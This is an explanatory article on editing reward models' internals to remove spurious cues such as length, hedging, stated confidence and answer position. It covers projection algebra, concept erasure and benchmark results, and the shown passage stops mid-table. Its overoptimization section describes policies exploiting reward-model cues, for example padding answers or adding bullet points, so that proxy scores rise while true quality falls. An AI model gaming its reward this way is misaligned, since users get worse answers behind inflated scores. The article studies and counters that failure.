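# Removing spurious features from language-model reward models through internal interventions

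## Reward models, unwanted cues and the tools for editing internals

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to give a response to a prompt a single score, which predicts how people would rank that response against others. Developers use this score in place of human judgments when there are too many responses for people to read. It helps them pick the best of several responses, filter training data and, most of all, train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of response that score well more likely. The language model that developers train with these scores, or whose responses they select from, is called the policy.

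Reward models also respond to spurious cues, which are properties that affect the score but should not count towards quality in the comparison being made. For example, a long answer may outscore a short one with the same content, and bold headings, a confident tone or agreement with the user may also raise the score. Whether a property is spurious depends on the comparison, since a numbered list improves a recipe but not a letter of condolence. One family of remedies edits the internal computation that produces the score and leaves the training data unchanged.

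### From preference pairs to a score

The training data for a reward model are pairs: one prompt, two responses and a record of which response a person chose. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the standard recipe. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which turns two scores into the probability that a judge picks response y₁ over response y₂ for prompt x:

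P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. Adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities or the loss, since the formula uses only score differences.

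A reward model is built on an ordinary language model. At every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer computes a hidden state, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. At the last token of an answer, the hidden state can carry information about the answer's topic, its length and whether its arithmetic is correct, all mixed together. To get a score, developers add a reward head, a vector w of the same length as the final hidden state h, and compute r = w·h by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. With h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 0.5), the score is 2.5. Everything that influences the score passes through this sum, which makes h and w tempting places to intervene.

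### How cues get into the score

The training loss does not separate quality from features that tend to accompany it. If people chose the answer with bullet points more often than not, for whatever reason, a bonus for bullet points lowers the loss. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, which is used to train many open reward models. When only one answer had list-style structure, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. A reward model with no other information about such a pair would minimize its loss by giving structure a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points.

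A real reward model has other information, so the bonus could shrink as the model learns what made those answers better, but apparently it often doesn't shrink enough. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one cue at a time (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest, and collected human judgments on 100 pairs per cue. On average, the cue correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. Reward models and people disagreed least about structure, in only about 15 percent of pairs, so calling it spurious in every case would be an overstatement.

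The length imbalance in preference data can be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest bias in a dataset where chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and where most pairs barely differ in length. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, plotted score against length for 4,000 answers and found a strong correlation. Some of that correlation may be justified, since longer answers often contain more. They argue that length is a confounder, tied to both the content people like and the labels, and is so easy to detect that models learn to use it as a shortcut. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, report the opposite bias in several newer reward models, which penalize long answers after their makers curated the data against verbosity.

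Preference data also introduces tone as a cue. Lambert traces part of chatbots' habit of agreeing with users to preference data that gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident, relative to being accurate. The opportunity to learn a given cue depends on a dataset's subject matter. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring personality traits in feedback data, puts structured formatting at above 60 percent in two general-purpose datasets and below 30 percent in PRISM, which focuses on value-laden topics.

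*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores an open reward model gave to three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which names quantum superposition, got 4.48. An incorrect copy that says "entanglement" instead got 4.47. The same incorrect copy with an added closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics got 4.66. The factual error lowered the score by 0.01, and the padding raised it by 0.19. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the padded incorrect explanation has a 54 percent chance of being preferred to the correct one.

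### Why optimization magnifies a small error

A bonus of a fifth of a point for an unwanted cue doesn't change which answer scores higher when one is clearly better. But optimization selects among the top-ranked candidates, which are so close in quality that the bonus determines which one is chosen.

The simplest form of it is best-of-N: sample N responses from the policy, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay as they were. If sixteen candidates are about equally good, the winner will tend to be the one with the most of the cue. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the weights. The policy writes answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of those that scored well. To keep the policy from drifting into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, developers subtract a penalty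 and maximize

r(x, y) − β · KL,

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. A policy identical to the starting model has a KL of zero. Best-of-N moves the distribution too, by a conventional reckoning of log N − (N − 1)/N: about 1.8 for 16 samples and 8.0 for 8,192.

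Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of increasing this pressure. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimized against a small model, the gold score rose, flattened out and then fell, while the small model's own score rose above it. For best-of-N, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). That curve peaks at d = α/(2β). In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

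Part of the gap between score and true quality is statistical. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality. Then on average only 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 percent, of any gain in score is real, and the rest is noise. But under these assumptions true quality would still rise, just more slowly than the score, and Gao and colleagues found that it fell. Either the noise was not normally distributed or some of the error was of another kind. Spurious cues are an obvious candidate because they aren't random, so a policy can learn to include one, such as bullet points, in every answer it writes.

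Reward models improve slowly with more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 8,192 samples per prompt and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons. The best attainable gain in gold score grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) rises by about 40 percent, while log M, which fits their smallest model almost as well, roughly doubles. Their setup concerns errors from having too few comparisons. If annotators themselves favor long answers, more of their choices will only teach the reward model that preference more precisely.

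### Directions and sparse features

Editing a cue out of a network requires first finding how the network represents it. Most attempts start from the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks encode many properties of a text as directions, which are unit vectors in hidden-state space. Under this hypothesis, the more of a property a text has, the further its hidden state lies along the corresponding direction.

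Contrast pairs, responses built to differ in one property only, are the usual way to find one. Fein and colleagues, who wanted a direction for hedging, took answers of the form "The answer is 12" and paired each with a copy that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They recorded the hidden state at the last token, just before the reward head, and computed the difference of means:

p = normalize(average h of hedged answers − average h of direct answers).

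In two dimensions, if the hedged answers average (1, 3) and the direct ones (1, 1), the difference is (0, 2) and the direction, scaled to length one, is (0, 1). Projecting it out means subtracting each hidden state's component along that direction. The method takes little compute but is a little crude, because anything else that separates the two groups also ends up in the direction. In this example that includes length, since the hedged copies are seven words longer than the direct ones.

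A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a finer instrument. It is a separate, smaller network that researchers train on a language model's hidden states, and it has two halves. The encoder E turns a hidden state h into a long list of activations, z = E(h), nearly all of them zero. The decoder D rebuilds the hidden state by adding up one direction for each active entry, multiplied by its activation. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, give the usual training loss:

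‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute activations, weighted by λ, which penalizes using many entries at once. Each entry of the dictionary is an SAE feature, and ideally it corresponds to something a person can name. For example, a hidden state in the middle of a heading might decompose into 3 times a "Markdown heading" direction plus 1.2 times a "French text" direction plus a few dozen smaller pieces. (Markdown is the light markup of asterisks and pound signs used to format bold type, headings and lists in chatbot answers.) Setting the first activation to zero and decoding removes the heading's contribution but keeps that of the French text. The rebuilt state never matches the original exactly, so this kind of edit always changes slightly more than its target.

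Internal edits differ from retraining on cleaned data and from correcting scores afterward. In retraining, developers add or relabel preference pairs and fit the weights again. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with pairs that mark the exaggerated answer as the worse one. Score correction treats the reward model as a black box and adjusts its output, for example by subtracting a fixed penalty per word.

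Internal interventions are appealing mostly for practical reasons. They apply to a finished reward model, add little computation when it runs, and need few labels. Sun and colleagues located formatting features with 500 synthetic pairs, whereas a preference dataset can contain hundreds of thousands. The interventions also don't require a formula for the cue, which is easy to write for word count but hard for hedging. Fein and colleagues also criticize length penalties because researchers usually tune them on scores pooled across many prompts. A penalty that looks right on pooled scores may not help in best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same prompt.

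### RM-Bench and RewardBench 2

An edit should reduce the cue's effect on the reward model's scores and leave the rest of its scoring intact. Tests of these edits repeatedly use two benchmarks, one mainly to measure the cue's effect and the other mainly to check the rest of the scoring.

RM-Bench, from Liu and colleagues, has about 1,300 prompts in chat, safety, math and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most cases, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognizing the stronger author. Each answer comes in a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed Markdown version. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, which Liu and colleagues sort into three splits. Guessing scores 50 percent on each split. The table gives the accuracies of two models from the original 2024 evaluation.

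| Split | Style of the right answer | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | More elaborate than the wrong one | 89.0 | 57.5 |
| Normal | Same as the wrong one | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| Hard | Plainer than the wrong one | 46.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model scored below chance when style favored the wrong answer. SOLAR has the opposite bias, so its Hard score overstates its ability. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three splits, so a higher Hard score means little until one checks how the Easy score changed. The splits cover only length and Markdown, not hedging or flattery.

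*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests general preference accuracy, in principle the share of comparisons in which the better response gets the higher score. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. In every domain except ties, the reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25 percent. Ties questions have several right answers, such as the colors of the rainbow. On these, the reward model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers wider than the spread among the right ones. The final score is the unweighted average over the six domains. If that score drops after an edit, this suggests that the edit removed something useful along with the cue.

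Malik and colleagues also found that, across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven tasks when each reward model picked the best of 16 answers. The correlation was much weaker for PPO. They trained policies with 17 reward models, and reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. However, results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or when their training prompts did not match.

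## What removing a direction does to a reward score

Projecting out a direction at the last hidden state takes only a few lines of algebra. If p is the direction for a cue such as length, and α is the multiple of the component along p to subtract, the hidden state h becomes

h' = h − α(p·h)p.

The reward head then reads h' in place of h, so the score becomes

w·h' = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p).

The edit subtracts from the score the product of the edit strength α, the amount of the cue in this answer (p·h), and the weight the head gives each unit of the cue (w·p). If w·p is zero, the edit doesn't change the score, even if the hidden state clearly encodes the cue. If w·p is negative, the reward model was penalizing the cue, and the edit removes that penalty. The same formula therefore works for a model that rewards long answers and for one that penalizes them.

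The size of w·p can depend on which examples are used to compute the direction. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) computed directions in eight reward models from pairs of good and deceptively polished answers. Directions from all the pairs were nearly perpendicular to the reward head (average cosine −0.05), so removing them would have changed the score little. Directions from only the pairs that the reward model had misranked had a cosine of +0.24.

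### Editing the hidden state and editing the head

Collecting the terms that multiply h gives

w·h' = w'·h, where w' = w − α(w·p)p.

Subtracting the direction from every hidden state therefore gives exactly the same scores as subtracting it once from the head. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) note the same equivalence for classifiers in *Null It Out*, a paper on removing gender from text representations. A developer can replace the old head with w' and run the model with no extra computation.

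Fein and colleagues edit the hidden state, while *HARVE* and the later *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edit the head. Given the same p and α, both kinds of edit would produce identical scores, so any difference in results has to come from how the methods choose p and α. The two kinds of edit have different effects if someone later retrains the head, because editing the head leaves the cue in h, where further training could pick it up again.

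### A worked example

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, quality and length, and the head is w = (1, 0.5), so a unit of length adds half as much to the reward as a unit of quality. If the contrast pairs differ only in length, the direction is p = (0, 1). Then w·p = 0.5, and an edit with α = 1 gives w' = (1, 0), so the reward no longer depends on length, as the developer wanted.

Now suppose the longer answers in the pairs were also somewhat better, so that the direction comes out as p = (0.6, 0.8). Then w·p = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and

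w' = (1, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3).

The model now gives quality 60 percent less weight and penalizes length. The table gives the scores of three answers under each head.

| Answer | (quality, length) | Original head (1, 0.5) | Clean edit (1, 0) | Mixed edit (0.4, −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and good | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Padded and weaker | (1.5, 3) | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Long and best | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

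Both edits fix the original mistake of ranking the padded answer above the short one. But the mixed edit also ranks the best answer below the short one. The two edits would get the same score on a benchmark made up only of short good answers and padded weak ones, much like the Hard split of RM-Bench.

The mixed direction is an example of entanglement, where the direction meant to represent a cue also represents something that should affect the score. The negative weight on length is called overcorrection because the edit replaces a bias with its opposite. Entanglement can cause overcorrection, and so can too high an edit strength. For example, with the clean direction and α = 1.5, the head becomes (1, −0.25), which gives length a negative weight.

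When p mixes quality with length, removing it produces a length penalty. An edit with α = 1 makes w'·p equal to zero, so a step along p doesn't change the edited head's score. If that step increases both quality and length, and the head still rewards quality, it must penalize length to keep the score unchanged. A more sophisticated projection can't avoid this, so the fix has to come from the pairs.

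### Removing several directions

Developers often want to remove more than one cue, and the cues' directions usually overlap. Subtracting each direction separately then removes the shared part twice. For the two directions above, this gives (1, 0.5) − 0.5(0, 1) − 1(0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8), an even larger length penalty.

The solution is to replace the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same space. Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization, which Fein and colleagues use, keeps the first direction, subtracts from the second its component along the first, and rescales the remainder to length one. Here (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8(0, 1) = (0.6, 0), which becomes (1, 0). The edit is then

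h' = h − α Σₖ (pₖ·h)pₖ.

*HARVE* instead stacks the directions as columns of a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to get a matrix U with perpendicular columns, dropping any direction that duplicates the others. The edited head is w' = w − αUUᵀw. The two methods give the same edit if their directions span the same space.

Removing each independent direction eliminates one dimension. In the two-dimensional example, removing both directions leaves w' = (0, 0), so every answer scores zero. A real hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and the damage from removing three or four depends on how much of the useful part of w lay in them.

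### What equal averages guarantee

The algebra gives the effect of removing a direction p but doesn't determine which p to remove. One way to choose p comes from research on concept erasure, which began largely as an effort to keep gender and race out of automated decisions.

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representation, project out the direction the classifier uses, and train a new classifier on what is left. They repeat this until no new classifier does better than always guessing the more common group. On word vectors labeled by gender, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 percent to 49.3 percent.

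One direction is enough for a property with two values. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single projection along the difference of means gives protection comparable to removing many directions, and disturbs the rest of the space less. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear predictor of a property can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every group has the same mean hidden state. With two groups, removing the direction between their means makes those means equal.

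One half of the proof assumes that the groups have the same mean. The average of a linear function over a group equals its value at the group's mean, so the function has the same average over every group. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average prediction, so the linear predictor does no better than a constant.

A reward head is a linear function of the last hidden state, so projecting out the difference between the mean hidden states of hedged and direct answers, with α = 1, makes the two groups score the same on average. The theorem covers every possible linear head, which is more than a finished reward model requires because it has only one.

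A four-point example from Belrose and colleagues, restated here in terms of answers, helps explain why INLP takes more rounds. Suppose an answer's length is the question's demand plus the writer's padding, each either +1 or −1. In coordinates (demand, length), the padded answers are (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the unpadded ones are (1, 0) and (−1, −2). Padding equals length minus demand, so a perfect classifier uses the direction (−1, 1). Projecting out that direction leaves the padded answers with a mean of (0.5, 0.5) and the unpadded ones with a mean of (−0.5, −0.5), and a second classifier can use that gap to predict padding. Projecting out the difference of the original means, which points along (0, 1), closes the gap in one step.

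For a property that comes in degrees, such as word count, the direction is the covariance between the hidden state and the amount of the property, instead of the difference of means. If the property only divides the data into two groups, both vectors point the same way. *BiasReducer* edits the head along the covariance direction. At full strength, this edit makes the score uncorrelated with the measured property on the data used to fit it.

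### Why whitening distorts less

Projecting out (0, 1) in the four-point example sets every answer's length to zero, including the length the question required. But the theorem requires only that the group means be equal, which leaves some freedom in what else to change.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses that freedom to make the smallest possible mean squared change to the hidden states. In the example, it replaces each answer's length with the question's demand, so (1, 2) and (1, 0) both become (1, 1). This removes the padding but keeps the length that demand predicts. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for the orthogonal projection. With the head (1, 0.5), the orthogonal projection leaves effective weights of (1, 0), while LEACE leaves (1.5, 0) because the length that demand predicts still adds to the score.

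The general procedure is to whiten the hidden states, project, and then undo the whitening. Whitening rescales and mixes the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. For a property with two values, the result is

h' = h − p · [u·(h − μ)] / (u·p), with u = Σ⁻¹p,

where p is the direction of the difference of means, μ the mean hidden state and Σ the covariance matrix. Setting u = p gives back the ordinary projection, apart from a constant. The matrix Σ records how well the other coordinates predict the component along p, and LEACE keeps the predictable part.

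LEACE can damage a model much less than an orthogonal projection does. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection. Removing random subspaces of the same size had no visible effect. However, LEACE can lengthen hidden states, which an orthogonal projection cannot do, and in some models they grew until the output broke down. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending the two projections.

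Fein and colleagues, *HARVE* and *BiasReducer* all use projections without whitening. One likely reason is that a few hundred pairs can be enough to estimate a usable difference of means, but estimating a covariance matrix over several thousand coordinates takes many more.

### Where the guarantee stops

Reward models rank answers, and two groups of answers can have the same average score but different chances of winning a comparison. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about linear scores in general. Suppose three hedged answers score 0, 0 and 3, and three direct answers each score 1. Both groups average 1, but direct answers outscore hedged ones in two-thirds of the pairings.

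The averages also hold only over the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be linearly undetectable across a full set of biographies but still detectable among the nurses' biographies. Likewise, an edited reward model could reward hedging on medical questions and penalize it on arithmetic, with the two effects canceling out on average. This would still distort best-of-N selection, which works one prompt at a time. Ravfogel and colleagues addressed the problem by training each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession, which removes gender information within each profession. Even then, the guarantee assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the data used to fit the edit.

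The theory doesn't solve entanglement either. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* discusses SPLINCE, a variant that equalizes the group means while preserving the hidden state's covariance with a task label. In the worked example with p = (0.6, 0.8), using SPLINCE with quality as the label would change the head to (1, −0.75). This keeps the full weight on quality but makes the length penalty more than twice as large as before. Equalizing average scores is the wrong goal when the long answers in the pairs really are better.

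All of these results concern what a linear model can recover. After INLP had reduced the linear classifier to chance, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same word vectors, and it predicted gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. The remaining information doesn't matter at the last hidden state of a reward model, where only a linear head uses it, but it matters a great deal in earlier layers, because the layers that follow are nonlinear and may reconstruct the cue. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without badly damaging the representation is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) attempts nonlinear erasure, but it measures leakage by training new classifiers on the edited representations, which can rule out only the kinds of classifier tried.

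An early edit also changes the inputs to every later layer. Belrose and colleagues found that erasers fitted separately to each layer of the unedited model may fail when applied together, so they fit the erasers in order, each on the output of the layers already edited. No single w' reproduces an early edit, so a developer has to measure its effect on the score instead of calculating it from w and p. This includes edits that target formatting features in the shallow layers, where Sun and colleagues found them concentrated.

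## Removing single directions for length, hedging and answer position

Fein and colleagues tested a method they call mechanistic reward shaping on five reward models. It finds a feature's direction by difference of means and removes that direction with an unwhitened projection. The method worked well for length and hedging, unevenly for the position of an answer in a list, and poorly for agreement with the user and bias toward certain models' writing styles.

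### The reward models and the contrast pairs

OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, released the oldest of the five reward models in 2023. It is built on a language model called DeBERTa. Three more, from Skywork's second series of reward models, are built on Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), is also built on Llama-3.1-8B. On RewardBench 2, the DeBERTa model scores 26.4, barely better than guessing, while the other four score between 69.8 and 89.4.

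Most of the tests use questions with known answers, to distinguish a preference for a cue from a preference for the better answer. The length test uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The hedging, confidence and position tests use a multiple-choice version of GSM8K and three other collections: MMLU (57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (questions with especially plausible wrong answers) and 18 tasks from BIG-Bench. For each collection, Fein and colleagues set aside 500 examples (1,172 for BIG-Bench) to find directions and tested on the rest.

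| Cue | One side of the contrast | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Verbose solution | Concise solution |
| Hedging | Answer with an opening phrase of doubt | Direct answer |
| Stated confidence | One of "low", "medium" or "high" | Another level |
| Position, multiple choice | Correct answer at option A, B, C or D | Correct answer at another option |
| Position, free-form | Correct answer listed first | Correct answer listed last |

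In the free-form position pairs, the responses are identical and only the prompts differ. The method can still find a direction because the hidden state at the last token also depends on the prompt. Confidence and multiple-choice position have more than two values, so Fein and colleagues use one direction per value and orthogonalize these directions with Gram-Schmidt before removing them.

### Length

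For each GSM8K problem, Fein and colleagues used a concise correct solution, a verbose correct one and an incorrect one. They made the verbose version by asking for a rewrite at least two to three times longer, with every step explained and the answer unchanged. They measured accuracy as how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. A correct solution should score higher than an incorrect one regardless of length, so a drop in accuracy on the verbose version is a mistake and not just a preference for brevity.

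| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect (%) | Verbose correct beats incorrect (%) | Gap, verbose minus concise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | +34.2 → +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | −11.8 → −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | −25.0 → −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | −7.5 → −5.5 |

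The DeBERTa model rewards verbosity, while the four newer ones penalize it. The same edit, with α = 1, narrows the accuracy gap between verbose and concise solutions in both cases. In three of the newer models, accuracy on verbose solutions rose by 8 to 19 points, while accuracy on concise ones moved by less than one point. Skywork-Llama-8B started with the smallest gap, and its two-point improvement was not statistically significant.

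The edit removed the DeBERTa model's length bias but did not make it better at identifying correct solutions. Before the edit, it ranked concise correct solutions above incorrect ones about half the time, no better than chance. Its 83.7 percent accuracy on verbose solutions therefore came almost entirely from their length, and after the edit it scored slightly below chance on both concise and verbose solutions. Removing a cue can improve a model's judgments only if the cue was masking an ability the model already had, as in AllenAI-Llama-8B.

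Fein and colleagues then tested removing the GSM8K direction on RewardBench 2, whose prompts go well beyond math. They measured the Spearman correlation between reward and response length, which compares the two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067 in the DeBERTa model. It rose in the other four, from 0.267 to 0.305 in Skywork-Llama-8B, from 0.296 to 0.305 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 0.465 to 0.496 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and from 0.369 to 0.441 in AllenAI-Llama-8B. Only the AllenAI rise was statistically significant.

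Removing a length direction can correctly raise the correlation between reward and length. Good answers are often longer than bad ones, so even a perfect reward would correlate with length to some extent. Suppose quality and length each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.40. The correct correlation between reward and length is then 0.40, not zero. If a reward model computes quality − 0.2 × length, its scores have a correlation of only 0.21 with length, and removing the penalty raises this to 0.40. If the model instead computes quality + 0.2 × length, removing the length term lowers the correlation from 0.55 to 0.40.

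Nobody knows the right value for RewardBench 2, so a rise by itself could mean either that the edit removed a penalty or that it added a bonus. The GSM8K results favor the first explanation, since the newer models penalized verbose solutions there and the edit reduced that penalty. The evidence is strongest for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had the largest penalty on GSM8K and the largest rise on RewardBench 2. For the Skywork models, the rises are small enough that the edit may have had very little effect outside math.

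### Hedged answers

Whether hedging should affect the score depends on whether the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues work from a normative ranking of four answers to the same question:

correct and direct > correct and hedged > incorrect and hedged > incorrect and direct.

Expressing doubt should lower the reward for a correct answer and raise it for a wrong one, but it should never make a correct answer score below a wrong one.

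All five models violated this ranking. Hedging the correct answer lowered its win rate against the incorrect one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points in the DeBERTa model to 30.6 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. After nulling, hedged correct answers did between 1.8 points worse and 3.6 points better than direct ones.

Removing a penalty on all hedging could also have removed a justified preference for direct answers, so Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one. Within each group, they compared the direct and hedged versions of the correct answer. The table shows their results averaged over the four question collections.

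| Reward model | Hedged correct beats direct incorrect (%) | Direct beats hedged, model had ranked correctly (%) | Direct beats hedged, model had ranked wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 40 → 49 | 70 → 59 | 54 → 40 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 28 → 60 | 99 → 63 | 91 → 39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 53 → 74 | 97 → 68 | 92 → 48 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52 → 75 | 95 → 72 | 74 → 33 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46 → 72 | 98 → 65 | 94 → 39 |

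Before the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B almost always scored the direct version higher, whether or not it had ranked the answers correctly. Afterward, it scored the direct version higher in 65 percent of cases where it had ranked the answers correctly and in 39 percent where it had not. The difference between these rates grew from about 4 percentage points to 26. It also grew in the other four models, though only slightly in DeBERTa.

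Equalizing the average scores of hedged and direct answers tends to push their win rates toward 50 percent, but it can't teach the model when doubt is appropriate. The split between 65 and 39 percent must come from information already in the hidden state, which a blanket penalty on hedging had outweighed.

However, the edit also weakens a preference the model should keep. Under the normative ranking, a direct correct answer should always beat its hedged copy. Among questions that Skywork-Llama-8B had ranked correctly, the edit reduced how often this happened from 98 to 65 percent. The model still favors direct answers in this group, so Fein and colleagues describe the preference as preserved, but it has lost most of its strength. For best-of-N selection on easy questions, where the model usually identifies the correct answer, the unedited model might score tone more accurately.

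The contrast pairs use a single template for hedging, so the direction could represent one stock phrase rather than doubt in general. To check this, Fein and colleagues looked for comparisons on RewardBench 2 where removing the direction changed which response the reward model preferred. They found 257 and asked GPT-5.1 to rate, from 1 to 10, how much uncertainty each response expressed, without telling it which response the model preferred before or after the edit. The responses preferred before the edit averaged 2.40, and those preferred after it averaged 3.29. The difference is modest but statistically clear, so the direction captures at least some hedging outside the template.

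### Stated confidence and the edit strength

A related test concerns explicitly stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models used for PPO favor high confidence scores regardless of answer quality, and linked this to the overconfidence that language models express after RLHF. That paper used scores from 0 to 10, but Fein and colleagues used "low", "medium" and "high" because they had found that some models favor particular numbers.

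They measured calibration as the Spearman correlation between the stated confidence level and whether the answer was correct. A well-calibrated model favors "high" for correct answers and "low" for incorrect ones, while a model that favors "high" for every answer gets a correlation near zero. They removed the directions for all three levels and varied the edit strength α.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
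|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | **0.386** | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | **0.146** | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | **0.332** | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | **0.353** | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | **0.037** |

Skywork-Qwen-8B went from mediocre calibration to the best of any model tested, but lost all of it when α rose from 1 to 1.5. The larger α probably overcorrected, turning a bonus for "high" into a bonus for "low", so that the model again favored one level regardless of the answer.

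Both Llama-based models, already the best calibrated of the five before editing, did best at α = 0.5, and full removal made them much worse than no edit. Fein and colleagues expected this because, in a model without a strong bias toward confident declarations, the same directions also carry the model's legitimate estimate of whether the answer is correct, so removing them removes some of that estimate. The damage from this entanglement depends on how well calibrated the model was before the edit.

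The figures don't quite support Fein and colleagues' claim that a suitable α significantly improves every model. The gain for Skywork-Llama-8B is 0.003, with an uncertainty of about 0.009 on each value. The best α in each row also comes from the same evaluation that reports the gain, so the gain is likely to be somewhat smaller on new data. In *HARVE*, Liu and colleagues chose the strength on a separate development set, using values from 1.10 to 2.50 for eight reward models. All of these exceed 1, the strength at which the calibration of Skywork-Llama-8B was already collapsing. The right strength evidently varies with both the cue and the model, and a developer needs labeled examples to find it.

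### Answer position

Language models that choose from a list often favor an option because of its position. Fein and colleagues were the first to look for this bias in reward models. In the multiple-choice test, they placed the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn and measured the bias as the standard deviation of the four accuracies. In the free-form test, the prompt named the options in a sentence ("The answer is either ..."), and they measured the bias as the difference in accuracy between listing the correct answer first and listing it last. Both measures would be zero for an unbiased model.

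The table again averages over the four collections, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Multiple choice: standard deviation | Free-form: gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 22.3 → 6.4 | 23.3 → 12.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 9.8 → 9.5 | 9.6 → 8.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 5.4 → 4.4 | 5.8 → 4.4 |
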